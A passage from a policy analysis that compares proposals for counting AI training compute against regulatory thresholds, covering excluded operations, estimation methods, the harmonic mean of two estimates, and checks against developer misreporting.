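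The point about international standards is good because a developer covered by laws in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany would not want to keep three different counts. But the lack of a standard is a weak argument for leaving the choice open indefinitely. The submission itself says that without a standard, measurements may be hard to compare. Companies that benefit from the freedom to choose also have little reason to speed up work on a standard.

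### Operations a developer may leave out

The Frontier Model Forum accepts any approximations whose combined effect on the total is less than 5%. For example, developers can leave out the compute for normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range, and for the small networks that assign tokens to experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

The limit is much tighter than the Commission's 30% margin, but it only covers approximations in the count, not the accuracy of the inputs. A developer that assumes 40% utilisation for a run that achieved 50% lowers its hardware-based estimate by 20%, and could still claim that it had left out no operations.

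The simple formula, 6 × P × D, fails the 5% test for Llama 3.1 405B because it gives about 6% less than the detailed count by Erben and colleagues. Erben and colleagues still recommend the formula in most cases. Under the Forum's rule, the developer would have to add the compute for comparisons between tokens, which the formula leaves out.

The Forum also leaves out recalculated activations, because recalculating them saves memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues list this as an exclusion that developers could exploit. If compute is a proxy for capability, the Forum has the better argument, because counting the recalculation can give two identical models different totals. But counting everything the chips did is easier to verify, since nobody has to subtract anything from the logs. Either rule would be more consistent than the Commission's guidelines, which leave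 the decision to each provider.

Discarded branches are experimental versions of a model that the developer abandons. The Forum excludes them because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues exclude them because such experiments contribute to the field in general. Casper and colleagues reply that the exclusion would hide a substantial part of development. The amounts are large, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. But much research serves several models, and counting all of it towards each one would overstate their totals.

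Excluding discarded work also makes the hardware-based method harder to apply, because it requires separating the chip-hours spent on discarded work from the rest. Suppose a run fails 60% of the way through, and the developer restarts it from a copy saved at 50%. The work done between those two points could count as a discarded branch or as part of the run. A fixed-method rule would need to settle such cases in advance so that the developer couldn't decide each one after seeing the total.

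Casper and colleagues are most concerned about the distillation loophole. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on material from its more powerful R1 model, but the widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes R1's training. Casper and colleagues credit the Commission's draft with counting teacher models, but the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training. Changing the formula would not close this loophole, because either formula counts the teacher's training only if the boundary includes it.

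Industry also objected to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. *Key concerns* argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix and cannot isolate the compute that generated the part they do use. But developers could often estimate that compute. For example, a developer that trained on a fifth of the tokens it generated could count a fifth of the compute.

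### Reasonable estimates and itemised reports

Casper and colleagues allow estimates where precise information isn't practical to get, and compare them with fair value in financial accounting. In their example, a developer that queries another company's closed model doesn't know how much compute the answers took, but could estimate it from the market price.

Suppose a developer spends $1 million on such queries, and renting a chip costs $2 an hour. If all the money goes on chip time, it buys 500,000 chip-hours. With an H100's 16-bit peak speed, that is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 0.9 × 10^23 at 5%. The provider's profit margin would lower both estimates. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of text generation and uses chips less efficiently than pre-training.

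The comparison with fair value is useful but incomplete. In accounting, the market price is the quantity being measured, while here it is a proxy for the number of operations. Casper and colleagues also did not adopt IFRS 13's requirement to apply valuation techniques consistently. But their condition that precise information must be unattainable would prevent a developer with good logs from using the customary 40%, as would the IAS 8 test for errors.

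To control estimates, they propose an auditable report that covers each activity in data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing separately. For each activity, the developer would give:

- a description and its purpose;
- any reliance on open resources, whose original compute the developer may leave out;
- whether its only purpose was to reduce risks to society, which would also allow an exemption;
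- the reasons for any estimates;
- the calculation and the resulting cost and compute.

An itemised report can show which assumption decides the result. Suppose a developer lists pre-training at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, using the architecture-based method, and reinforcement learning at 1.4 × 10^24, using 4 million H100 hours at 10% utilisation. The total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the European threshold. At 15% utilisation, reinforcement learning would come to 2.1 × 10^24 and the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. An auditor would know from the itemised figures, but not from a single total, to ask for the utilisation logs from reinforcement learning.

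The developer has to show only the calculation it used, so the auditor might not be able to recompute the figure from the report by another method. The annex by Erben and colleagues asks for more. Providers would have to keep, and be ready to hand over, details of the computing cluster for each phase, the training duration, the parameter counts, the estimation method and its assumptions, and both the measured utilisation and the utilisation predicted from smaller experiments. With both utilisation figures, an auditor could see whether a developer had kept using a low forecast after achieving higher utilisation.

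The annex's list omits the number of training tokens, which the architecture-based method requires. The omission is probably accidental, since token counts are requested elsewhere in the study. Erben and colleagues would also accept averages instead of logs for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Averages are reasonable for routine reports, but the developer should keep the logs in case a regulator doubts the average.

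Companies have objected to disclosing some of these inputs. The industry paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked that companies be allowed to report the amount of training data as a range instead of to two significant figures, to protect trade secrets. A range can make the cross-check useless. If a model has 120 billion parameters and its developer discloses only that it was trained on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the architecture-based estimate ranges from 0.72 × 10^25 to 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

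### Combining two estimates with the harmonic mean

The harmonic mean of two estimates, a and b, is

2 × a × b / (a + b)

Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean as a more robust measurement but don't explain why they prefer it to other averages. It is always less than twice the lower estimate, which is its most important property for a threshold. If the higher estimate is r times the lower one, the harmonic mean is 2r/(1 + r) times the lower one, and this factor approaches 2 as r grows but never reaches it. The table gives each result as a multiple of the lower estimate.

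| Higher estimate | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 5.50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 50.50 |

The harmonic mean works well when the estimates are made honestly and are close together. For two independent estimates with a standard deviation of 20%, it is on average about 2% too low, while the higher of the two is on average 11% too high. Averaging also reduces the random error to about 14%.

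The two invented models from the first section have harmonic means of 0.99 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so Model 1 is just below the European threshold and Model 2 is above it. The developer can no longer decide which model falls below the threshold by choosing a method, but it can still choose its inputs. If it argues that Model 2's utilisation was 32% instead of 40%, that model's harmonic mean drops to about 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also below the threshold.

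The results are worse when the estimates are far apart. For Llama 3.2 1B, with estimates of 6.6 × 10^22 and 6.6 × 10^23, the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23, the arithmetic mean is 3.6 × 10^23, and the highest-estimate rule gives 6.6 × 10^23. All three are above the threshold for a general-purpose model, but the harmonic mean is only slightly above it. Even if the chips had run for ten times as long, the harmonic mean would be no more than 1.3 × 10^23.

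When one estimate is ten times the other, cutting the lower one by 10% reduces the harmonic mean by about 9%, while cutting the higher one by 10% reduces it by only 1%. A developer would therefore focus on making one estimate as low as it can defend. If that estimate is below 0.5 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is below the European threshold whatever the other estimate is.

The harmonic mean protects developers against an inflated figure. If someone wrongly combined the 8-bit peak with 40% utilisation for DeepSeek-V3, the two estimates would be 3.3 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24, and their harmonic mean would be 4.7 × 10^24. But developers near a threshold usually want a low total, so regulators have more reason to worry about underestimates.

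### Gaps between twofold and tenfold

Erben and colleagues would also compare the two estimates to check whether a developer is reporting honestly. They treat a difference of up to twofold as normal, and one of more than tenfold as implausible and therefore evidence of non-compliance. Most suspicious cases would probably fall between these limits.

The table shows pairs of estimates, in units of 10^25 FLOP, whose harmonic mean is exactly 10^25 FLOP. If either estimate in a pair were slightly lower, the model would fall below the threshold.

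| Gap | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Fivefold | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Tenfold | 0.55 | 5.5 |

A developer whose hardware-based estimate was five times the threshold could therefore report a total below the threshold without exceeding the tenfold limit, if it could defend an architecture-based estimate of 0.55 × 10^25.

The study offers some guidance on intermediate gaps. If the hardware-based estimate differs significantly from the simple formula's result, the study calls for a more detailed count, and the regulator can ask the developer to justify both estimates and disclose their inputs. But the study gives no number for "significantly", so the response would depend on the official handling the case.

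The Commission's 30% margin implies a possible threshold of 1.86, because two estimates that differ by more than that factor can't both be within 30% of the same reported figure. If the gap is larger, the developer should have to explain which estimate is wrong or which activities only one of them covers. This would not burden most developers if the average gap that Erben and colleagues found, a factor of 1.4, is typical.

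Near the threshold, even a small gap can change the legal result. The gaps for the two invented models both do, although neither would look suspicious. A regulator would do better to examine every model for which the two methods give different legal results, whatever the size of the gap.

A very large gap can also have an innocent cause. Before rounding, the Llama 3.2 1B estimates differ by a factor of 9.9 at 50% utilisation and 10.1 at 51%, so whether the model counts as suspicious depends on a single percentage point of utilisation. Most of that gap probably comes from work that the formula doesn't count, not from misreporting. A tenfold gap is a good reason to question a developer, but it isn't by itself strong evidence that the developer broke a rule.

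### Fraud and independent checks

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the information for both. Suppose both methods give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a run. If the developer omits a fifth of the tokens and a fifth of the chip-hours from its report, both estimates fall to 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP and still agree. Even if a developer is honest, its two estimates will agree automatically if it derives utilisation from the token formula.

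Erben and colleagues also suggest checking the developer's chip-hours against the electricity used in training. The Commission has since consulted on how to measure AI's energy use, including training and hardware, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. A standard way to measure energy use would make this check more reliable, though the regulator would still need an electricity figure from someone other than the developer.

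Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence, because they record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split a run between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. Erben and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Either measure could help a regulator decide where to look, but neither would give an exact total.

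### The proposals and the three consistency rules

The table compares the proposals with the three rules. Its last row gives the lowest figures, in units of 10^25 FLOP, that the developer of the two invented models could report without changing the inputs or boundary.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Formula or hardware, depending on context | Reasonable estimates, with guidance from regulators | Both methods, combined by harmonic mean |
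| Fixed-method rule | No | No | No declaration, but the same two methods for every model |
| Input-disclosure rule | No | Partly: calculations and reasons for each activity | Largely: inputs for both methods, to the regulator |
| Highest-estimate rule | No | No | No |
| Models 1 and 2 | 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.99 and 1.06 |

None of the three proposals requires a developer to keep the same method over time, give reasons for changing it or recalculate earlier figures. Casper and colleagues want consistent implementation across companies and jurisdictions, but they don't address consistency from one report to the next. An auditor could notice a change of method by comparing two itemised reports, but each report would comply with their principles as long as its estimates were reasonable.

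Erben and colleagues' proposal comes closest to the fixed-method rule. If all developers have to use both methods and combine them in the same way, they have little opportunity to switch methods. They can still choose between the simple formula and a detailed count for the architecture-based estimate.

The Forum's brief would also give regulators fewer figures to compare, making a change of method harder to notice. Under its proposal, developers would report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and add little information. Developers could decide for themselves which variant is best.

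Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit the standards quarterly or every six months to keep up with new training techniques. Two models released half a year apart could then have totals calculated under different rules. Unless developers restated the older total, a reader couldn't tell whether a difference came from the models or the change in rules.

Two papers address other weaknesses of compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts thresholds as a first screen for capable models but notes that no existing regime imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported training compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant runs.
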